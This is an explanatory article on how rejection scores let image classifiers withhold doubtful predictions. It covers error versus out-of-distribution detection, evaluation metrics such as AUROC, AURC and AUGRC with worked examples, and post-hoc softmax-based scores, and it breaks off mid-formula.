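# How rejection scores separate safe from unsafe predictions in image classifiers

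## Rejection scores and the inputs they guard against

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog" or the ten digits. Its developers train it on labelled pictures and then use it on new ones. It returns a label for every picture, including those it gets wrong and those that show nothing on the list. A rejection score is a number that accompanies the label and is higher when there is more reason to distrust it. A system can use the score to withhold a doubtful prediction and pass the picture to a person or a fallback procedure. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of fire detection. A detector has to catch real smoke, but people stop trusting it if fog, steam or odd lighting keeps setting it off.

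### From picture to label

A picture enters the network as an array of pixel values. Each layer computes weighted sums of the values it receives, using weights set during training, then applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer. Near the end, the picture has become a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called the *features*. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each known class. These sums, called *logits*, can be any real numbers, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction.

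Most classifiers then turn the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* function. For $K$ known classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Every $p_k$ is positive and together they add up to one. The largest logit gives the largest probability, so softmax never changes the label.

Softmax affects how certain a label looks. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier produces a logit of 6 for cat and 2 for dog. Softmax gives cat a probability of 98%. Logits of −6 and −10 also give 98%, because the formula depends only on the differences between logits. A picture of a frog might well score low on both classes and still be labeled a cat with near certainty. The exponential in softmax also turns small gaps between logits into high probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives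 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its average probability for the digit it picked was 91%.

The probabilities of the known classes add up to 100%, which leaves none for "something else". *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) explains that adding an "unknown" class does not generally solve this, because the class would need training examples and nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that is not on the list. The standard design relies on what researchers call the closed-world assumption, that the pictures a classifier receives in use come from the same source as its training data. Users break this assumption without meaning to, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*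 (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people uploading selfies to a food classifier.

### The accept-or-reject rule

Write $f(x)$ for the label the classifier gives to picture $x$, $s(x)$ for the rejection score and $\tau$ for a threshold. The rule is

$$m(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } s(x) \le \tau \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } s(x) > \tau \end{cases}$$

The score and the threshold together make a *monitor*, which runs beside the classifier and accepts or rejects each prediction. A simple score is one minus the largest softmax probability. With this score and a threshold of $\tau = 0.2$, the monitor rejects every prediction whose probability is under 80%. Lowering the threshold makes it reject more predictions, including some correct ones.

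From here on, a higher score always means more reason to refuse a prediction. Papers differ on this convention. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use confidence scores, where high values mean trust and the system refuses any prediction that scores below the threshold. Li and colleagues do the same. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, count unsafe predictions as the positive class and note that other authors do the reverse. Multiplying a score and its threshold by −1 converts one convention into the other without changing which predictions the system refuses, but a reader who assumes the wrong sign can easily misread a formula or a results table.

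The information a rejection score uses determines which inputs it can guard against. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes three arrangements. A *separated* rejector uses only the input and filters inputs before they reach the classifier. It works with any classifier and saves computation on the inputs it stops. But it has no information about where the classifier goes wrong, so in practice it only detects inputs unlike the training data. A *dependent* rejector uses information from the classifier, such as its probabilities, so it can also flag familiar-looking inputs that fall between two classes. Developers can add it to a finished classifier, but it can be no better than the information it uses. An *integrated* rejector is part of the classifier and is trained with it, which may improve both but usually requires a new training method.

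### Three kinds of threat

Classifiers make mistakes even on pictures from the same source as their training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The network labels 93.7% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, so it gets about one in sixteen wrong. A monitor has to deal with those errors and with three further threats.

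**New-class inputs** are pictures whose true class is not on the classifier's list, like a frog shown to a cat-or-dog classifier, so any label it gives them is wrong. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) means from a source other than the training data, and the opposite is *in-distribution* (ID). Some new-class inputs resemble the known classes much more than others do. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. A meerkat is *near-OOD* for this classifier because it is at least another animal in a similar kind of photograph, while a picture of a house number is *far-OOD*.

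Under **covariate shift**, an image's appearance changes but its true class stays the same. Rain, a failing sensor or a change of lighting can cause it. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4, so more than a third of its predictions were still right at the brightest setting. Jaeger and colleagues also count unfamiliar varieties of a known class as shifts that preserve the label. For example, a breed of ape missing from the training data is still an ape, and the ape-or-bear classifier can still get it right.

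**Adversarial changes** are deliberate alterations meant to make the network fail with high confidence, typically by adjusting pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. For example, the network may label a photograph of a truck "plane" even though the photograph looks untouched. Yang and colleagues classify such images as covariate shift because the true class stays the same, while Guérin and colleagues treat them separately because of the malicious intent. The intent matters for a monitor because an attacker searches for changes that produce a confident mistake, whereas the changes caused by bad weather are not chosen to fool the network.

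Adversarial attacks can fail, and a classifier can still recognize many blurred or brightened images. Dang and colleagues note that a classifier's predictions on adversarial and shifted images can therefore include correct ones, and that the proportion depends on how strongly the images were altered. Its predictions on images from new classes are always wrong.

### Two meanings of "unsafe"

A monitor should reject unsafe predictions, but researchers define "unsafe" in two ways. Under the first definition, a prediction is unsafe if it is wrong. Guérin and colleagues call detecting these predictions *out-of-model-scope* detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it labels correctly. Under the second, a prediction is unsafe if the input is out-of-distribution, whether or not the label is correct. Combining the two definitions gives four cases. The examples are for a network trained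 on CIFAR-10.

| | In-distribution input | Out-of-distribution input |
|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | An ordinary test photograph of a cat, labelled "cat". Safe under both definitions. | The same cat at four times the brightness, still labelled "cat". Safe under the error definition, unsafe under the OOD definition. |
| **Wrong prediction** | An unaltered test photograph of a frog that the network mislabels. Unsafe under the error definition, safe under the OOD definition. | A picture of a dinosaur, which has to receive one of the ten labels. Unsafe under both definitions. |

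The definitions give different results for the bright cat and the mislabelled frog. A monitor that followed the OOD definition perfectly would refuse the cat, so the system would lose a correct prediction, which engineers call a loss of availability. It would also accept the frog and let a wrong prediction through. If new-class inputs are the only threat, the top right cell is empty, because no prediction for them can be right. The bottom left cell is empty only if the classifier makes no errors on its own test set.

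The argument for the OOD definition is that a network should do well on data like its training data and cannot be relied on elsewhere, so unfamiliarity can stand in for error. Also, whether a picture is OOD depends only on the training data, so one collection of OOD pictures can be used to test monitors on any number of networks. Under the error definition, replacing the network moves pictures from one row of the table to the other.

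The line between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a photograph at brightness factor 2, where four predictions in five are still correct, should count as OOD, and find no principled answer. By convention, the test set that belongs to the training data counts as ID and any other data the experimenter brings in counts as OOD. Deciding whether a prediction is correct requires only the prediction and the true label. The true label is usually clear, though a dog may be so badly overexposed that people would hesitate to call it a dog. Like Guérin and colleagues, Jaeger and colleagues argue that when the purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, researchers should test scores against those failures. They make an exception for anomaly detection, where there may be no classification task and hence no errors to count.

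### From character recognition to neural networks

The reject option is decades older than today's image classifiers. Chow (1957) treated the reading of characters by machine as a statistical decision, with separate weights for an error, a rejection and a correct reading. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for trading errors against rejections. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a rejection a loss of $c$ and a correct answer no loss. If the most probable class has probability $p$, accepting it has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so rejection is better whenever $p$ is below $1 - c$. With $c = 0.2$, the cut-off is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not require the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A usable score therefore need not be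 a probability, provided that it puts inputs on the correct side of the cut-off.

Chow's proof assumes that the class probabilities are known exactly, but in practice they are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that a single threshold on estimated probabilities can be worse than a separate threshold for each class. On satellite-style images of farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy when rejecting the same share of images. However, the thresholds were fitted on the test data, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

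The other assumption was that every class is known, so the only reason to refuse a prediction was ambiguity between known classes. Dalitz credits Dubuisson and Masson (1993) with adding the *distance reject*, for inputs too far from all the training examples to belong to any known class. Hendrickx and colleagues call the two kinds ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. More training data does not always remove ambiguity, since two classes may overlap in everything the classifier can measure.

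Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether one score, a neural network's largest softmax probability, could detect both wrong predictions and inputs unlike the training data. The score was a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction was correct, averaging 80% for wrong predictions on CIFAR-10. It was much better at ranking predictions. A random correct prediction scored higher than a random wrong one 93% of the time, and a CIFAR-10 test picture scored higher than a photograph from a collection of scenes 95% of the time. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term "out-of-distribution detection" comes from their paper.

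Later research mostly separated the two problems again. *Misclassification detection*, or failure prediction, means finding wrong predictions among ordinary test images. *Selective classification* continues Chow's work by studying how low the error rate can go for a given share of accepted predictions. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) takes the term "selective classifier" from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). *OOD detection* concentrates on inputs from new classes. *Open-set recognition* does too, and also requires the classifier to label the known classes accurately, so Yang and colleagues consider it essentially the same problem as OOD detection.

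Each field has its own test data and evaluation practices, and methods from different fields are seldom compared. Jaeger and colleagues list three ways of training a network to produce a confidence score, two from misclassification detection and selective classification and one from OOD detection. The three are technically very similar, but nobody had compared them before. In 2026, Li and colleagues found that most work still treated OOD detection and failure prediction as separate problems.

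## How separability is measured

To test a rejection score, researchers run a classifier on images with known labels and origins and sort its predictions into safe and unsafe under one of the two definitions. They then compute the score for every prediction and plot a histogram of the scores for each group. In practice the histograms overlap, so every threshold accepts some unsafe predictions, rejects some safe ones, or does both.

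The table below describes an invented test with 100 safe and 100 unsafe predictions.

| Rejection score | Safe predictions | Unsafe predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 5 | 35 |

### The ROC curve and its area

A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 refuses 35 unsafe predictions and 5 safe ones. These counts rise to 65 and 10 at a threshold of 0.6, 85 and 20 at 0.4, and 95 and 40 at 0.2. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots these pairs, with the share of safe predictions refused on the horizontal axis and the share of unsafe predictions refused on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor refuses nothing, and ends at the top right, where it refuses everything. A random score follows the diagonal, while a perfect score goes straight up the left edge and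 then along the top.

*AUROC* is the area under the curve. Each small step to the right adds one more refused safe prediction, and the height of the curve there is the share of unsafe predictions that score higher than it. The area is the average of these heights, so it equals the probability that a random unsafe prediction scores higher than a random safe one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, gives the definition with half credit for ties:

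$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{unsafe}} > s_{\text{safe}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{unsafe}} = s_{\text{safe}})$$

If all scores in the same row of the table count as ties, the invented test has an AUROC of 0.874. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all would not change it. It also does not depend on the sizes of the two groups, so it would still be 0.874 with 1,000 safe predictions spread over the rows in the same proportions.

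AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use because they reject half of the safe predictions. *FPR@95* is the share of unsafe predictions that the monitor accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of safe ones. In the invented test, that threshold is 0.8 and FPR@95 is 65%, so a monitor with a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.874 can still accept most unsafe predictions at a realistic threshold.

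### Which class counts as positive

The "FP" in FPR@95 stands for "false positive", and what that means depends on which class the researcher calls positive.

| Event | Name if unsafe is positive | Name if safe is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor refuses an unsafe prediction | True positive | True negative |
| Monitor accepts an unsafe prediction | False negative | False positive |
| Monitor refuses a safe prediction | False positive | False negative |
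| Monitor accepts a safe prediction | True negative | True positive |

FPR@95 as defined above takes its name from the right-hand column. Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on OOD detection, treats OOD inputs as positive. It sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of them, then reports the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags. In the invented test, this threshold is 0.2 and FPR@95 is 40% instead of 65%. Lower is better in both versions, so a reader can easily compare two numbers without noticing that they measure different things.

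AUROC does not have this problem. If a researcher swaps the positive and negative classes and reverses the sign of the score, AUROC stays the same. Doing only one of these turns an AUROC of 0.874 into 0.126, which is usually easy to spot.

*AUPR*, the area under the precision-recall curve, does change with the positive class. Suppose unsafe is positive. *Precision* is then the share of refused predictions that are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe predictions that the monitor refuses. A common way to compute the area is *average precision*. It lowers the threshold step by step and weights the precision $P_j$ at each step by the gain in recall:

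$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

Precision compares counts from the two groups, so it depends on the size of each group. Here are the results for the invented test, first as given and then with ten times as many safe predictions.

| Measure | 100 safe, 100 unsafe | 1,000 safe, 100 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| AUPR, unsafe positive | 0.824 | 0.346 |
| AUPR, safe positive | 0.849 | 0.980 |

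The score separates the groups equally well in both columns. An AUPR of 0.980 is only about 0.07 higher than a random score would reach, because the average precision of a random score equals the share of positives, here about 0.91. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, gives a simulated example with rare positives in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is only 0.32.

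In OOD tests, the experimenter decides how many OOD images to include, and this choice affects AUPR. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* therefore reports average precision separately for each share of OOD data. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, computes AUPR once with OOD images as the positive class and once with in-distribution images, then reports the harmonic mean of the two. When "unsafe" means "wrong", the classifier's error rate sets the share of unsafe predictions, so the AUPR values of two classifiers are hard to compare.

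Many researchers prefer AUPR when unsafe cases are rare because they consider AUROC too optimistic in that setting. *What Information Matters?* gives this reason. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They searched over 1.5 million papers for the origin of the claim and found that it was often made without a citation or credited to papers that do not argue for it. They also proved that swapping two wrongly ordered neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but raises AUPR more if the pair is near the top. The choice should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, however rare the unsafe cases are.

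The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on which class is treated as positive. When unsafe predictions are the positive class, AUPR mostly reflects the order among the highest rejection scores, where a mistake means rejecting a safe prediction. Confident errors have low rejection scores, so they affect this version little, but they have the most effect when safe predictions are the positive class.

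### Risk and coverage

AUROC measures only the ranking, but the user of a monitored classifier also cares how many errors remain among the accepted predictions. *Coverage* is the share of predictions that the monitor accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. For $N$ predictions with scores $s_i$, let $e_i$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \le \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \le \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \le \tau]}$$

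where $\mathbf{1}[s_i \le \tau]$ is 1 if the monitor accepts prediction $i$ and 0 otherwise. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports results for a network that makes 708 errors on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The rejection score was one minus the largest softmax probability. The 5,000 most confident predictions contained only 8 errors, a selective risk of 0.16%. The risk was 1.23% at 80% coverage, 3.14% at 90%, and 7.08% at full coverage.

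The classifier's accuracy limits what any score can achieve, because a score can rank correct predictions first but cannot make more predictions correct. If a share $p$ of predictions is correct and the monitor accepts a share $c$, accuracy among the accepted predictions is at most $\min(1, p/c)$. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (*One Score, Two Decisions*, 2026) recommend checking this limit before comparing scores. The small language models they tested on diagnosing very rare diseases were right at most 4.6% of the time. Even a perfect score that accepted only a tenth of the answers could not have raised accuracy among them above 46%.

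*AURC* is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. The usual method sorts predictions from most to least confident, computes the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on up to all $N$, and averages these rates. A perfect rejection score would put every error at the end of the list. *Excess AURC* is AURC minus the AURC of that ordering.

The subtraction is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking, but it does not fully remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy. A random score has an excess AURC of about 0.05 on a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time and about 0.25 on one that is wrong 30% of the time. The perfect ordering can also be unreachable. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) note in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier cannot tell which of its answers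 about them are wrong.

### The generalized risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a different area, *AUGRC*, which is the area under the curve of *generalized risk* against coverage. Generalized risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all predictions, including refused ones. It equals selective risk times coverage, and it is the probability that a new prediction will be both wrong and accepted, which they call a silent failure. AUGRC is therefore the average rate of silent failures over all coverages.

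AUGRC has an exact formula in terms of accuracy and the AUROC for detecting errors. Averaging over all coverages amounts to drawing one prediction at random and setting the threshold at its score. Now draw a second prediction. AUGRC is the probability that the second prediction is wrong and the monitor accepts it, which means that it is at least as confident as the first. This can happen in two ways, depending on the first prediction (ties aside):

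- If the first prediction is also wrong, the pair consists of two errors. This has probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$, where acc is accuracy. Either error is equally likely to be the more confident one, so this case contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$.
- If the first prediction is right, the pair has probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$. The error is the more confident of the two with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$.

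Adding the two contributions gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

A perfect ranking makes the first term zero and leaves the second, which only a more accurate classifier can reduce. Gogulapati's network has an accuracy of 0.929 and an AUROC of 0.923, so the formula gives about 0.0076, of which the second term contributes 0.0025.

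The formula also shows that, for a fixed classifier, AUGRC decreases linearly as AUROC increases. The two measures therefore rank any set of rejection scores in the same order, so their agreement is not extra evidence, and AUGRC adds information only when comparing classifiers that differ in accuracy.

### An example with ten predictions

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and gets two wrong. Scores A, B and C each rank these predictions from most confident (rank 1) to least confident (rank 10), and place the two errors at different ranks.

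| Score | Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 9 | 0.625 | 0.080 | 0.131 | 0.100 |
| B | 3 and 10 | 0.625 | 0.080 | 0.153 | 0.122 |
| C | 4 and 8 | 0.563 | 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.112 |
| Perfect | 9 and 10 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0 |

AUROC is calculated from 16 pairs, each with one error and one correct prediction. Under A, the error at rank 4 is less confident than 3 correct predictions and the error at rank 9 is less confident than 7, so 10 of the 16 pairs are in the right order. Under B, the counts are 2 and 8, which also total 10. The formula gives an AUGRC of $0.375 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.08$ for both. The trapezoid rule, which joins the points of the generalized-risk curve with straight lines, gives the same value.

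AURC is different because each error rate has its own denominator. Under A, the error rates for the first 1 through 10 predictions are 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 2/9 and 2/10, which average 0.131. Moving from A to B shifts one error from rank 4 to rank 3 and the other from rank 9 to rank 10. The first shift adds 1/3 to the sum of the rates, because the first three predictions now include an error, while the second removes only 1/9. For AUGRC the denominator is always 10, so the two shifts cancel.

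In general, an error at rank $r$ adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

to AURC. With ten predictions, an error at rank 1 counts 29 times as much as one at rank 10. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the equivalent for unlimited data. AURC is then an ordinary average error rate in which each prediction has weight $-\ln u$, where $u$ is the share of predictions that are at least as confident. The weight is 4.6 at the top 1% mark, 0.7 at the middle and 0.1 at the 90% mark.

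Because of these weights, score C has a better AURC than score B, even though it ranks errors worse by AUROC and has the same accuracy.

### The dispute over AURC

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure of how well a classifier's failures are detected. They reasoned that a system can avoid silent failures either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them, and that a measure should reward both. Reporting accuracy and AUROC separately leaves the reader to decide how much each should count. AURC combines them in one number with a practical meaning, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all coverages. It also works for any score, including those that are not probabilities.

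Traub and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote that earlier recommendation, later argued that AURC combines the two badly. They set out five requirements for a measure that averages over thresholds.

| Requirement | Meaning | Measures that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | It responds to both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking | AUROC |
| Monotonicity | It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays fixed | AURC, excess AURC, AUROC, Brier score |
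| Interpretable ranking | Ranking quality reflects how far the order is from the best one | AURC, excess AURC |
| Any score | It works for scores that do not come from the classifier's output | Brier score |
| Any error measure | It can use other costs than simply right or wrong | AUROC, Brier score; AURC and excess AURC in part |

The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. AUGRC meets all five requirements. AURC fails on monotonicity, as in the example of scores B and C above.

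To see whether this matters in practice, Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets, using Jaeger and colleagues' test framework. They ranked the scores on 500 random resamples of each test set so that the order would not depend on a few images. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets.

On CIFAR-10, AURC favoured a system called MCD-PE over one called DG-Res, even though DG-Res had higher accuracy and a better ranking of errors. DG-Res is a network trained with an extra output for "no answer", which serves as its rejection score. MCD-PE averages many slightly altered runs of a network and measures how spread out the resulting probabilities are. AURC favoured MCD-PE because DG-Res made a few very confident errors. Four of its 446 errors produced the first four peaks of its risk curve. The most confident errors of both systems were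 on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test labels.

Giving extra weight to confident errors is sometimes appropriate. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, point out that a low error rate often matters more than high coverage in fields such as medical diagnosis. They report the full AURC and also the area under only the low-coverage part of the curve, divided by that part's width. If a hospital plans to accept only the most confident fifth of predictions, errors among them matter a great deal, and a partial area is more informative than the full AURC or AUGRC. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for the same purpose. For comparing methods with no particular use in mind, AUGRC is easier to defend because it cannot get worse when accuracy or ranking improves.

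Later work has studied how to estimate AURC. Zhou and colleagues showed that estimates from a finite test set are generally biased, but the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$ for $n$ images. An older approximation called SELE did not reliably improve with more data. Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to lower AURC directly. One network on CIFAR-10 reached an AURC of 0.0447 this way, compared with 0.0497 after further training on the standard loss. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares the AURC weights with those of inverse focal loss, an existing training loss.

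AURC values from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the trapezoid rule, starts the curve at a coverage of $1/n$ and divides the area by the width of the remaining coverage range. With that method, score A's AURC would be 0.134 instead of 0.131. The paper also warns that pooling predictions from five separately trained and calibrated models can give an AURC very different from the average of the five models' AURCs.

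Another objection to AURC, which also applies to AUGRC and AUROC, is that counting every error the same ignores how serious each one is. A self-driving car that mistakes a lorry for a bus has made a less serious error than one that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one makes more serious errors, and that the order of two systems can reverse when seriousness is taken into account. The benchmark is for language models, but the proof uses only the ranked list of right and wrong answers. AUGRC can take seriousness into account if the researcher replaces the zeros and ones with a weight for each error, but the formula relating AUGRC to AUROC then no longer applies.

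### Scores that change the classifier

Some rejection scores require a different training method or average several runs of the network, which changes the predictions. AUROC on errors is not a fair way to compare such scores, because each system makes different errors, so each score has to detect a different set of errors.

Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors on 100 images and its rejection score detects them with an AUROC of 0.8. A second classifier makes the same errors and 10 more, but gives the new ones the highest rejection scores. If the ranking is otherwise unchanged, its AUROC rises to about 0.9, only because the added errors are easy to detect. AUGRC, for which lower is better, worsens from 0.023 to 0.036.

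Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this. ConfidNet is a small network trained to estimate the probability that a classifier gave to the true class. Its inventors reported a better AUROC than for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages 50 runs of a network with random units switched off. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this but also found that dropout had made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the AURC was 0.067 for dropout and 0.073 for ConfidNet, so dropout was the better system overall. Traub and colleagues reported AUGRC values that also favour dropout, at 0.053 against 0.058.

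A risk-coverage curve describes a classifier and a score together, so Liang and colleagues advise keeping the classifier fixed when comparing scores alone. This works for post-hoc scores, but for methods that retrain the network, researchers have to compare whole systems and should report accuracy too.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is *calibrated* if its values match how often the predictions are right. For example, 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions.

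A calibrated score can be useless for rejection. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and assigns every image 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores cannot rank one prediction above another. Conversely, halving every confidence value ruins calibration but does not change the ranking, so AUROC, AURC and AUGRC stay the same.

For this reason, common methods of improving calibration do little to improve rejection. Rabanser and Papernot show that any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. The most widely used method, *temperature scaling*, divides all logits by the same number $T$ before softmax. This never changes the predicted class, but with more than two classes it can change how images are ranked. Suppose there are four classes, and one image has logits (10, 9, −10, −10) and another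 has (2.5, 0, 0, 0). At $T = 1$ their largest probabilities are 73% and 80%, so the second image looks safer, but at $T = 2$ they are 62% and 54%, so the first does.

Such changes are usually small. In tests by Rabanser and Papernot with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly lowered ECE but barely changed excess AURC. Averaging five separately trained networks improved excess AURC most, because it reordered the predictions. Some calibration methods damage the ranking. *Histogram binning*, for example, replaces all scores in a range with a single value, so the monitor can't rank the predictions in that range.

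In Gogulapati's experiment, adding a signal to a score slightly improved its calibration but worsened its ranking of predictions. The original score combined the largest softmax probability with the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. The added signal was the distance between the image's features and those typical of the predicted class. It lowered ECE from 0.026 to 0.019, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881 and raised the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions from 8 to 34. The results come from a single trained network, although the drop in AUROC was far larger than the variation from resampling the test images.

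Calibration still matters when a person reads the score or when a rule such as Chow's cut-off depends on its value. A developer who sets the threshold by measuring errors on labelled images needs only scores that rank the predictions well.

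## Scores computed from the classifier's outputs

The rejection scores that need the least computation use numbers the classifier already produces. Developers can add them to a finished network without retraining it, so researchers call them *post-hoc* scores. The simplest are computed directly from the softmax probabilities or the logits. Others require a small change to the image, the features or the last layer's weights, and are then computed from the resulting logits.

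### Scores from the softmax probabilities

The *maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the standard baseline. As a rejection score it is

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

If the probabilities were accurate, this would be the chance that the prediction is wrong, and Chow's rule would apply directly. Write $z_{(1)}$ for the largest logit, $z_{(2)}$ for the second largest and so on. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_{(1)}}$ gives

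$$\max_k p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)})}}$$

so MSP depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others.

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect classification errors, with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The classifiers' error rates were about 2%, 5% and 21% respectively, so MSP performed worst on the dataset with the most errors. When the digit network was given inputs from new classes, the AUROC for detecting them was 0.96 for other handwritten characters but only 0.85 for printed letters. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was hard to beat.

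MSP ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. *Entropy* takes this into account:

$$s_{\text{ent}} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the probabilities from the uniform distribution. This equals $\log K$ minus the entropy, so both scores rank images by confidence in the same order. They found that its results closely tracked those of MSP.

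*DOCTOR*, which Granese and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the squares of the probabilities:

$$s_{\text{DOCTOR}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2} - 1$$

DOCTOR is the odds that a guess is wrong when the guess and the true class are drawn independently from the softmax probabilities. The guess is right with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$.

All three scores rank images in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose a network with eight classes gives image A probabilities of 60% and 40% for two classes and practically nothing for the rest, and gives image B 65% for one class and 5% for each of the other seven. MSP gives A the higher rejection score, 0.40 against 0.35. Entropy gives B the higher score, 1.33 against 0.67, and so does DOCTOR, 1.27 against 0.92. Such disagreements seem to matter little in practice. When Liang, Peng and Sun compared scores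 for selective classification, the curves for DOCTOR and MSP nearly coincided, so they left DOCTOR out of their plots.

*GEN*, which Liu, Lochman and Zach proposed in 2023, is a generalized entropy that gives small probabilities much more influence:

$$s_{\text{GEN}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_{(j)}^{\gamma}\,(1-p_{(j)})^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

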